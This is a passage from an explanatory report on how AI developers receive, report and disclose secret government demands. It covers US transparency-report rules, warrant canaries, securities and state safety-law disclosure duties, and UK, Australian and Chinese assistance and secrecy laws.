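The second developer has no order to obey, so it could say "none." But if it says "none" one year and "0–99" the next, readers will guess that a letter has arrived. A company that expects letters eventually may therefore prefer to use the range from the start.

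A company that uses either of the two most detailed formats must wait longer, 540 days, before including the first surveillance order for a new product. The longer delay doesn't apply to an improved version of something already public, so it probably wouldn't cover a new chatbot model but might cover a separate agent that sends email. The statute also lets the company and the government agree on another format. For example, a developer could ask to publish exact figures once they are five years old.

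### Twitter's suit over exact numbers

Twitter wanted to publish more precise figures for the second half of 2013. The FBI decided they were classified and let the company release only a redacted report. Twitter sued in 2014, arguing that the redactions violated the First Amendment.

Twitter lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023). The court applied strict scrutiny, as it had when reviewing the secrecy of individual NSLs, but found the redactions narrow enough. The judges had read classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, and they accepted that exact figures could show foreign adversaries "what communication channels to avoid and which to use." Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the government's unclassified evidence was enough to justify it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

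EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference to classification and national security." Techdirt complained in *Ninth Circuit Tells Twitter It Can’t Reveal Exactly How Many* that a company that received 20 letters had to report the same range as one that received 498.

The court's reasoning is strongest for a service that receives very few orders. If a chatbot company could report that it had received zero surveillance orders, a spy would learn that nobody was using such orders to watch its users. It is harder to see how totals from 2013 could have helped an adversary in 2023. The government would say that old figures still reveal its methods, but outsiders can't judge how serious that danger is without the classified evidence.

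### What AI developers' reports count

Several AI developers publish transparency reports, which are periodic counts of the government demands they receive. The table gives figures for ordinary law enforcement requests, with the number that led the company to hand over data in parentheses.

| Company and period | Account details and other non-content data | Content, such as prompts and answers | Emergency requests |
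|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI grew about elevenfold in 18 months. Anthropic's count started at zero, and the company also received seven requests to preserve data while an agency sought legal authority to obtain it. A low disclosure rate doesn't necessarily mean a company resisted, because some requests may name accounts that don't exist.

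The two companies chose different formats for reporting national security demands. OpenAI reported 0–249 demands, affecting 0–249 accounts, for the second half of 2025. Anthropic reported 0–99 demands, affecting 0–99 accounts, for all of 2024. Anthropic's range is narrower but is published much later. If Anthropic keeps to calendar years, a letter it received in January 2026 can't be included in its published total until the end of 2027. Both companies' ranges include zero, so either may have received no national security demands in the period it reported.

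Google has published counts of government requests since 2010, but they have long covered accounts across its services, so it is hard to pick out requests for conversations with its Gemini models. Microsoft reports law enforcement, national security and civil requests separately.

These reports count demands for user data. They have no category for an export control letter, an informal request to stop research, or a request to change or delay a model. Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July 2026, lists 11.4 million banned accounts, reports of child abuse material and the company's legal request reports, but does not count government demands about models. A reader who relied on that page would not have learned of the Commerce Department's June order, which Anthropic disclosed in a separate statement.

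Reports from older technology companies have had similar gaps. In December 2023, Senator Ron Wyden revealed that governments were demanding records of the notifications that apps send to phones through Apple and Google. Apple said that the federal government had barred it from sharing information about these demands, and that it would add them to its reports now that the practice was public.

No such bar applies to most demands about models. Section 1874 covers only NSLs and surveillance orders, so a developer can give exact counts of informal requests and export letters unless classification, a contract or another order prevents it. An imaginary developer might write:

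> Between January and June, officials asked us twice to delay a model or restrict who could use it. We agreed once, for 14 days, and declined once. We also received one binding export order, which we announced in March. We accepted one request to stop a line of research, and that pause is still in force.

The developer would need a rule for which requests to count, since officials make suggestions at many meetings. It could count every request that led it to change its plans and every request it refused. Because there are so few developers and their release dates are so visible, readers might guess which model a request involved. That risk may justify waiting six months to publish the entry, but it is a weak reason never to publish it. Officials might respond by hinting instead of asking clearly, but the rule would still count a hint if the developer acted on it.

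### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to reveal secret demands through a warrant canary, a published statement that no such demand has arrived, which the company withdraws when one does. For example, a developer might post on the first of each month, "We have never received a national security letter." If a letter comes on May 20, the developer posts nothing on June 1 and answers no questions. Around 2002, the librarian Jessamyn West designed library signs on the same principle, which stated that the FBI had not been there and told visitors to watch for the sign's removal.

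The legal theory is that a government may order a company to stay silent but can't order it to lie. The Supreme Court has often limited the government's power to make people speak. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), it held that New Hampshire could not punish a man for covering the state motto on his license plate. A company forced to keep posting "we have received no letters" after receiving one would be in a worse position than he was, because it would be deceiving its own customers.

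The government has a good reply. The NSL statute forbids a company to disclose that the FBI has sought records, and a company that sends a prearranged signal has arguably done so. The company created its own dilemma by choosing to use a canary. The *Twitter* ruling also helps the government, because an adversary can learn much the same thing from a missing canary as from an exact count.

No American court appears to have decided the question. Companies have little reason to become the test case, since the likely penalty is contempt of court, and the government may prefer not to risk a ruling that protects canaries. A cautious lawyer might tell a company to leave the canary up while asking a judge for permission to remove it. In the meantime, readers would be relying on a statement they had no way of knowing was false.

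Even when a canary disappears, readers may learn little from it. Apple said in its first transparency report, in November 2013, that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It dropped the sentence from later reports, and some readers inferred that an order had arrived. But the Justice Department had changed the rules on reporting in January 2014, which could also explain the omission. When Reddit's canary disappeared in 2016, its chief executive said only that he had been advised not to comment.

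Riseup, an email service for activists, let its warrant canary lapse in late 2016, and some users feared political surveillance. In February 2017 it explained that it had received two sealed warrants in criminal investigations, one into an extortion ring that attacked websites and the other into people using ransomware. The canary had been so broad that an ordinary criminal gag order was enough to keep Riseup from renewing it. Riseup then adopted a narrower canary.

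No AI developer appears to publish a canary for demands on its research or models, and nobody seems to have publicly proposed one in detail. The closest precedent, which concerned private contracts rather than government orders, is a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. It tracked whether former employees had said they were free to criticize the company.

A broad AI canary, such as "no government has asked us to delay a model," would have been useless by the middle of 2026. A developer also doesn't need a canary for informal requests, because it can usually disclose them. A narrow statement would be more useful. Cloudflare has published statements that it has never done certain things, such as weakening its encryption at the request of law enforcement. An AI developer could write, "We have never trained a public model to report on its users to a government."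 If that sentence disappeared, readers would have good reason to worry. But removing it would also reveal much more about the secret order than removing a broad statement would, so a judge would be more likely to treat the removal as a violation.

### What investors must hear

American companies don't have to tell investors everything that matters. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that shareholders can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), the main antifraud rule, but can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because it leaves out an important fact. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks it was holding, and the Court noted that "no comment" would generally have counted as silence. The antifraud rule also covers private companies that sell shares to investors.

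Companies that are selling shares to the public or are already listed on an exchange must also describe their main risks. Investors can sue if a registration statement for new shares omits an important fact that the rules require it to include. In April 2025, Nvidia told investors that a new license requirement on one of its chips could cost it about $5.5 billion, six days after the government had privately told the company of the requirement.

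Two national security exemptions apply, and both are narrow:

- Rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbid companies to put classified information in their filings. The company must instead file a statement from the responsible agency that the information is classified or that a decision is pending.
- The Securities Exchange Act excuses a company from its duties to keep accurate books and accounting controls where it acts on a "specific, written directive" from an agency head who has the president's authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency head renews it in writing.

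The second exemption covers accounting records, so it does not permit a company to deceive investors. Neither exemption applies when an official merely asks an executive to be discreet. If an informal request makes the company lose an important product launch, its lawyers have to apply the ordinary disclosure rules.

Defense contractors commonly include revenue from classified work in their totals and tell investors that they have programs they can't describe. They often add that these programs carry much the same business risks as their other government work. This approach is reasonable for a company with hundreds of contracts, but it would be risky for a developer with one large classified contract that depended on a disputed change to its safeguards, because investors would take the statement about similar risks to mean that the contract was ordinary.

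### Government orders in Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the filing seen before publication, lists three government actions from 2026 that the filing discusses: the president's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon's supply chain risk label, and the June export restrictions. Anthropic told investors that the first two might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions" and that measures like the export restrictions could recur.

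*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its views might lead to selective enforcement of rules or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. The filing mentions a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for testing models before release. The dispute over the Pentagon's label was unresolved. Nolan reports that a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the label in September, a month after another court sided with Anthropic, and that the company asked the full court to rehear the case.

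Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the filing may omit the risk that the government takes control of the company and pays shareholders far less than its $1.4 trillion target valuation. Nolan, however, includes "possible nationalization" among the political risks. They may disagree mainly about how specific a warning needs to be.

A warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent, Alphabet, which had repeated general warnings about security problems without mentioning a flaw it had already found in its Google+ social network. A developer that has already delayed a model for an agency should therefore not tell investors only that officials "could" request delays.

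The NSA's request to pause cryptography research is a harder case. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, the month the company published its prospectus. Whether Anthropic had to tell investors depends largely on whether a reasonable investor would have considered the pause important. The pause probably had little effect on revenue, because Anthropic sells general models and not code-breaking. A long delay to its best model would matter more, and so would a commitment it had to keep in order to go on selling abroad, like those in the June 30 letter that lifted the export controls. Investors can't judge the risk that such controls will return unless they know roughly what the company promised.

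Executives who know of an undisclosed demand that would move the share price must also not trade the company's shares. Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of Qwest, was convicted of insider trading in 2007 for selling shares while he knew of undisclosed risks to the company's revenue. The company's lawyers should therefore review share sales and public filings together, checking both against the log of government requests.

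### Redactions in safety documents

State AI laws require developers to publish safety information whether or not they sell shares. California's SB 53 lets developers redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer that redacts something must include a note describing the redaction's "character and justification" as far as those concerns permit.

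A blank space marked "redacted" would therefore usually fall short. A better note might read:

> We have removed two paragraphs describing how we tested this model's hacking ability, because they could help an attacker. A federal agency asked us to remove them. The removed text includes one test that the model failed.

Readers can tell from the last sentence that the missing passage contains bad news. If the failure itself were classified, the developer could drop that sentence, but it should then also remove any claim elsewhere in the document that the model passed "our tests." The right to redact lets a company withhold a fact, but not replace it with a false statement. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

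An official's request also doesn't by itself make a redaction "necessary". The request may alert the developer to a danger it had missed, but the developer still has to decide whether publication would cause harm. Embarrassment to an agency isn't one of the listed grounds for redaction. Enforcement could be difficult, though, because a state lawyer without a security clearance can't read classified text to check whether a redaction was justified.

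Two other provisions could require a developer to disclose part of a secret arrangement. A large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Supplying an agency with a version that has weaker safeguards might trigger this requirement. The company could redact much of the report, or skip it if publication strictly conflicted with its federal contract. It should record which ground it relied on, because it must explain redactions but apparently need not explain its use of the contract exception.

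New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The March 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law, and its redaction rule appears to be essentially the same, including the duty to describe what was redacted and why. A developer can probably use one explanation for both states.

Neither law requires a developer to publish a government demand just because it received one. If an agency asks for a two-week delay and the developer agrees without changing the model or its framework, both laws let the developer say nothing.

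### Silence, a partial statement or a delay

When the government demands one user's records, the company is usually right to say nothing publicly beyond the counts of demands it is permitted to publish, because the public loses little and disclosure could ruin an investigation. Silence is harder to defend when a demand changes a product that millions of people use. If the news leaks, customers will also wonder what else the company has kept from them.

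Under securities law, a company is rarely sued just for saying nothing about a late model, but it may be sued over what an incomplete explanation leaves out. Silence can therefore look safer than candor. However, it is hard to stay silent once reporters and investors start asking why the model is late, and a rushed answer is more likely to mislead than one prepared in advance.

OpenAI's announcement of the limited GPT-5.6 release in June was partial but fairly informative. The company attributed the delay to the government and said it had shared details of the first users with the authorities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI defers public rollout of GPT‑5.6*. This was useful to those customers, who might not have expected their details to be shared.

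A less candid company might have written, "We are delaying the release to allow more safety testing." That could be true and still mislead, because most readers would assume that the company had found a problem and decided on the delay itself. "We have received no order to change our models" misleads in a similar way if the company changed one after a phone call from an official. The joint statement on cryptography from Anthropic and OpenAI described the findings accurately but misled readers about who made the decision, because it left out the NSA's request to pause the research.

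Before publishing a partial statement, the company should ask someone who doesn't know the secret to read it and say what they think happened. If that person gets an important point wrong, the company should add the missing fact or, if it can't lawfully do so, cut the sentence that caused the mistake. For example, "The release will be later than we planned, and we can't discuss the reason" is less satisfying than a story about safety testing, but nobody will have to correct it later.

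Delay works well when a fact is dangerous only for a while. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Similarly, under SEC rules, a listed company must normally report an important cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is important, but the attorney general can postpone the report for a limited time if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Those rules would cover a theft of model weights but not a government's request to the company, so a developer has to set its own deadline for disclosing a request.

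The company could write, "We have left out some details of a government request. We will publish them by March 1, or explain on that date why we can't." An agency may ask for more time, sometimes with good reason, but the first statement should still include the date, because a company that promises only to say more "when appropriate" will usually keep putting it off.

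## Handling demands from more than one government

A developer with staff, users and servers in several countries can receive a secret demand from any of those countries' governments, and one country's secrecy rule may forbid a disclosure that another country's law requires. If the British government gives a secret order to a developer's London subsidiary, the subsidiary's lawyers may be unable to disclose it to the parent company in San Francisco, a privacy regulator in Dublin, or an American judge who asks who can read users' chats.

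Storing data abroad doesn't free a company from these demands. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American communication companies to produce data they control even if it is stored on a foreign server, and British law can require a company to act outside Britain. The table compares the main foreign legal powers with the most familiar American one.

| Demand | What it can require | Who approves it | Whom the company may tell | May it publish a count? |
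|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national security letter | Customer records | Senior FBI official | People needed to comply, lawyers, others the FBI approves | Yes, in ranges |
| British technical capability notice | An ability to help with later warrants, including by removing encryption | Home Secretary and a judicial commissioner | An oversight commissioner, and anyone the Home Secretary permits | Only with permission |
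| Australian compulsory notice | Help with existing tools, or new tools | Agency head, or the attorney-general for new tools | People needed to comply, lawyers, oversight bodies | Yes, totals for six months or more |
| Chinese intelligence request | "Support, assistance and cooperation" | Intelligence agency | The law lists nobody | The law doesn't provide for it |

### Britain's technical capability notices

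A technical capability notice requires a company to keep or build the ability to hand over data when officials later bring a warrant. Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing and domestic security, must consider the notice necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must also approve it. The notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds new requirements.

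The act applies to "telecommunications operators," which the Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) interprets broadly enough to include webmail, messaging and cloud services. A chatbot that stores its users' conversations is probably covered too, although no court appears to have decided this.

The British secrecy rule is stricter than the American one. The company, its employees and anyone else working for it may not reveal the notice's existence or contents "to any other person" without the Home Secretary's permission. The code lists legal advisers, and contractors who help carry out the notice, among the people the Home Secretary might allow a company to tell, whereas an American company that receives a national security letter can call its lawyer without permission. The government enforces the British rule through the civil courts, so a first breach would normally lead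 to an injunction rather than a prosecution.

The company gets some warning, because the Home Secretary must consult it before giving a notice. During the consultation they agree who at the company will receive the notice. That is the best time to ask permission to tell a lawyer, the necessary engineers, a security reviewer and a director. The company can also ask for a review, which may take up to 180 days. During the review it generally doesn't have to make the changes the notice requires, but it must not make other changes that would reduce its ability to help the government.

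### Apple's challenge

Apple offers an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, that encrypts most of a customer's iCloud data with keys that only the customer's devices hold. On February 7, 2025, the Washington Post reported that Britain's Home Secretary had served Apple with a notice in January requiring access to such data worldwide. Later in February, Apple withdrew the setting in Britain. It could tell customers about the change without saying whether a notice was the reason. According to a March 2025 letter released by Senator Wyden's office, Apple told Congress that British law would bar it from disclosing a notice if it had received one, and Google gave a similar answer.

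Apple took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about British surveillance. The Home Office wanted the tribunal to leave the first hearing off its public list. Singh and Johnson (2025), in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, called that "a truly extraordinary step" and published the date, case number and judges' names, but not the names of the parties.

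The Home Office also asked the tribunal to keep the "bare details" secret, meaning the existence of the claim, its subject and the names of the parties. The judges refused on April 7, although the legal test strongly favored the Home Secretary. They had to accept her view of the danger unless it was irrational or otherwise legally flawed. They kept most of their reasons private and did not confirm that Apple had received a notice. When members of Congress asked for Apple to be free to talk to them, the judges replied that they had no power to allow it.

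In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported on October 1 that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. Five days later the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances," according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026.

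By then Britain had let Apple brief the US attorney general, the vice president and their staff, but forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress. In a September letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), Wyden and Representative Warren Davidson objected that a foreign ministry was deciding which branch of the American government Apple could inform. Apple had to either withhold information from Congress or break British law.

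On November 19, the tribunal finally allowed public confirmation of the notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about it. Newspapers had cited government sources, and the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or political advisers had authorized those briefings. The permission to brief American officials also counted against the government's policy of neither confirming nor denying such notices, according to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026).

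The notice's contents remain secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five arguments entirely in public. One is about whether the power covers interception outside Britain, and the other is about whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police (*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026).

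An AI developer may not be able to rely on the November ruling. Apple had evidence from leaks, official briefings and public remarks by the US president, and confirmation still took almost two years. A smaller company whose notice never reached a newspaper would have little of that evidence. The April 2025 ruling may help such a company more, because it suggests that a company that sues can at least make the existence of its lawsuit public.

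Outsiders can also test the law without a leak. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate claim that the group brought with two individuals and Liberty, another rights group. The tribunal had planned to hear that claim on "assumed facts," which lets judges rule on what a notice could lawfully require without anyone confirming the contents of Apple's notice.

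### Australia's assistance law

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, passed in December 2018, created three kinds of demand. A technical assistance request is voluntary. A technical assistance notice compels a company to help in a way it already can. A technical capability notice compels it to build something new, and needs the agreement of both the attorney-general and the communications minister. The act covers companies that provide an electronic service to even one user in Australia, so it probably applies to most large AI developers.

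The act forbids agencies to demand a "systemic weakness," roughly a weakness that would endanger the security of people who aren't targets. A company that receives a proposal for a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge.

In Australia, revealing a government demand without authority can bring up to five years in prison, even if compliance is voluntary. A company may therefore refuse a request and still be unable to tell its customers that it received one. It may, however, consult a lawyer, tell the people whose help it needs to comply, and publish the total number of demands it receives. It can also ask the agency for permission to say more. In the United States, by contrast, a company can usually disclose an informal request.

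Soon after the act passed, technology workers began to worry that an agency could order an individual engineer to insert a weakness and hide it from her employer. They worried because the act defines a provider as a "person" who does certain things, such as developing software for an online service, and that definition could seem to include an engineer. AgileBits, the Canadian company behind the password manager 1Password, wrote that it did not yet know whether it would need extra monitoring of staff subject to Australian law.

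The Department of Home Affairs replied on its website that the law was aimed at companies, not their employees. Agencies would serve notices on the business itself, and an individual would receive one only if he was a sole trader. That is the more natural reading, since one engineer can rarely provide what a notice requires. But the department's reply doesn't change the statute, and James Renwick, the official who independently reviews Australia's security laws, recommended in 2020 that Parliament write the sole-trader limit into the act.

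### China's duty to assist

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. People who obstruct the work or leak its secrets can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the conduct is a crime. Because the duty applies to citizens as well as companies, the Australian engineers' worry is much better founded in China.

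Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. Chinese officials say they do not ask companies to break local law by handing over data held abroad, and defenders of the law point out that it also requires agencies to act lawfully and protect individual rights. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, has argued that the exact wording matters less than both sides suppose, because a company has no independent court where it can enforce the limits. For a developer, this is the main difference from Britain and Australia, where the laws are also broad but judges sometimes rule against the government.

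Evidence about AI developers is limited. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that the company had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's founding company. This transfer between businesses doesn't show that an intelligence agency received anything. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and sharing user information with them, but gave no public proof. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memo making similar accusations against Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Alibaba denied them.

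No one appears to have published an order to an AI developer under China's intelligence law, but because the law requires secrecy, this is weak evidence that none has been issued. The possibility of secret orders is a poor reason to treat employees with Chinese passports as suspects, and doing so would be unfair. Limiting what any single employee can copy or change protects the company whichever government applies the pressure.

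### The Project Nimbus allegation

A government customer may want to know when another government obtains its data. In October 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel had required such notice in Project Nimbus, its $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon for cloud computing and AI services.

According to the report, which drew on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents, the companies agreed to pay Israel within 24 hours of handing its data to a foreign authority under a gag order. The amount would identify the foreign country by its telephone code, with 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) and 3,900 for Italy (+39). If the order prevented the companies from signaling even the country, they would pay 100,000 shekels.

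Google said it was categorically wrong to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations in the United States or anywhere else. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its confidentiality duties. The Israeli finance ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law. The report did not establish that either company had sent such a payment.

If the clause exists as described, using it would be hard to defend. A warrant canary at least relies on a company's silence, but this payment would be a deliberate message in an agreed code, and it could reveal a gagged demand as clearly as an email. If the companies received a gagged demand that triggered the clause, they would have to break either the contract or the gag order.

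As a lawful alternative, a developer can promise in its contract with a government customer to refer foreign authorities to the customer first, to challenge gag orders where there are grounds, and to notify the customer as soon as the law allows. Better still, the customer can hold its own encryption keys, so that the developer has little readable data to give a foreign authority.

### Preparing before a demand arrives

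The company should first map which legal entity holds each kind of data and each copy of a model. For an imaginary American developer, the map might look like this:

| Entity | What it holds | Governments most likely to demand it | Can the entity hand it over alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US parent | Model weights and all users' chats | United States, and others where it has users | Yes, with two approvals |
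| London subsidiary | Research code and test models | Britain | Research code only; copying a model needs approval in the US |
| Sydney subsidiary | Sales contracts | Australia | Yes, but it has no access to chats or weights |
| Cloud supplier in Singapore | Encrypted backups | Singapore | Yes, but the US parent holds the keys |

A developer that maps which offices can access which data often finds access that nobody needs. If the Sydney sales team can search all users' chats, the Australian government could obtain those chats by serving a notice on that office. The developer can easily remove the access before a demand arrives, but removing it afterward may look like obstruction.

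Releasing user data, copying a model's weights or changing a public product should require approval from two people, in different countries where possible. This makes it harder for any government to succeed by intimidating one engineer, but it can also mean disclosing a secret demand to someone abroad. Suppose a British notice requires a developer's UK subsidiary to change the chat system, and the second approver is in California. The subsidiary's lawyer must get the Home Secretary's permission to tell her about the notice before asking her to approve the change. Nobody should invent a bug report to get her approval. Without permission, the subsidiary can truthfully reply that it can't make the change on its own. The government may then serve the parent company directly, as British law allows for a technical capability notice, and the parent's lawyers will learn of it that way.

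US export rules may bar the London colleague from seeing the technology she is supposed to approve. The company needs a deputy for each approver and should check their nationalities against its export licenses.

Each office also needs the name of a local lawyer who knows the country's surveillance law and has agreed to take urgent calls. The engagement letter should make the subsidiary the client, even if the parent pays the bill. Otherwise the lawyer may have to report the demand to people the subsidiary isn't allowed to tell. In Britain, the company should use the consultation to ask for permission to tell this lawyer about any notice.

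A parent company and its subsidiaries should agree in writing on what the parent will be told about government demands. A workable rule is that a subsidiary tells the parent's general counsel everything the law allows, and the subsidiary's own directors decide how to handle anything it can't share. Those directors need enough money and authority to challenge an order without explaining the expense to the parent. The parent should promise not to press local staff for information they can't legally disclose, or punish them for withholding it.

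When the subsidiary needs help, it should request permission for particular people and give a practical reason:

> We cannot carry out this notice without engineers in California. Please allow us to tell the parent company's general counsel, two named engineers and one security reviewer what the notice requires.

Officials who want the work done have a reason to agree. The parent should not ask its subsidiaries to certify every month that they have received no secret orders, because the certificate would work as a private warrant canary.

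### Where no lawful answer exists

Some laws have provisions for avoiding conflicts with the laws of other countries. Australia gives most technology companies a defense if a notice requires them to do something in a foreign country that would break that country's law. Under the British code, the Home Secretary is to work with companies to avoid such conflicts, and may permit disclosure to regulators in exceptional circumstances. A developer facing a question from the Irish privacy regulator could ask the Home Secretary for permission to answer. If the Home Secretary refuses and the regulator has the power to compel an answer, the developer can't obey both.

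American courts may enforce a demand for records even when foreign law forbids the company to comply. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that had refused to produce records for an investigation into North Korea's weapons program. The banks had argued that Chinese law required the request to go through the Chinese government. China's Data Security Law of 2021 strengthened that rule by forbidding companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. An AI developer that keeps chats there could therefore have to choose between breaking Chinese law and disobeying an American court.

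A congressional subpoena to a company under a British notice would create a similar conflict. The company could ask Congress for time, ask the Home Secretary for permission and offer to answer in a closed session. But the British rule has no exception for closed sessions or for an American judge who reads the answer privately. Wyden and Biggs (2025) asked the Trump administration whether British law and the two countries' data-sharing agreement allowed a company under a gag order to notify the US government. An express exception allowing companies to notify courts and legislatures as well as ministries would solve much of the problem between allies, but companies can't create one by contract.

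If both governments refuse to yield, the company has to break one law or withdraw from whatever makes it subject to both. Senior executives and the board should make that choice, as far as they may lawfully know the facts, rather than leave it to a local employee who could go to prison for it. Withdrawal may mean ending a feature, as Apple did, or closing an office, but it usually helps only with future demands. Deleting data or moving it abroad after a demand arrives may be a separate offense. A developer therefore has the most freedom before it opens an office or stores any chats in a country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, which loses them customers but avoids many of these conflicts.
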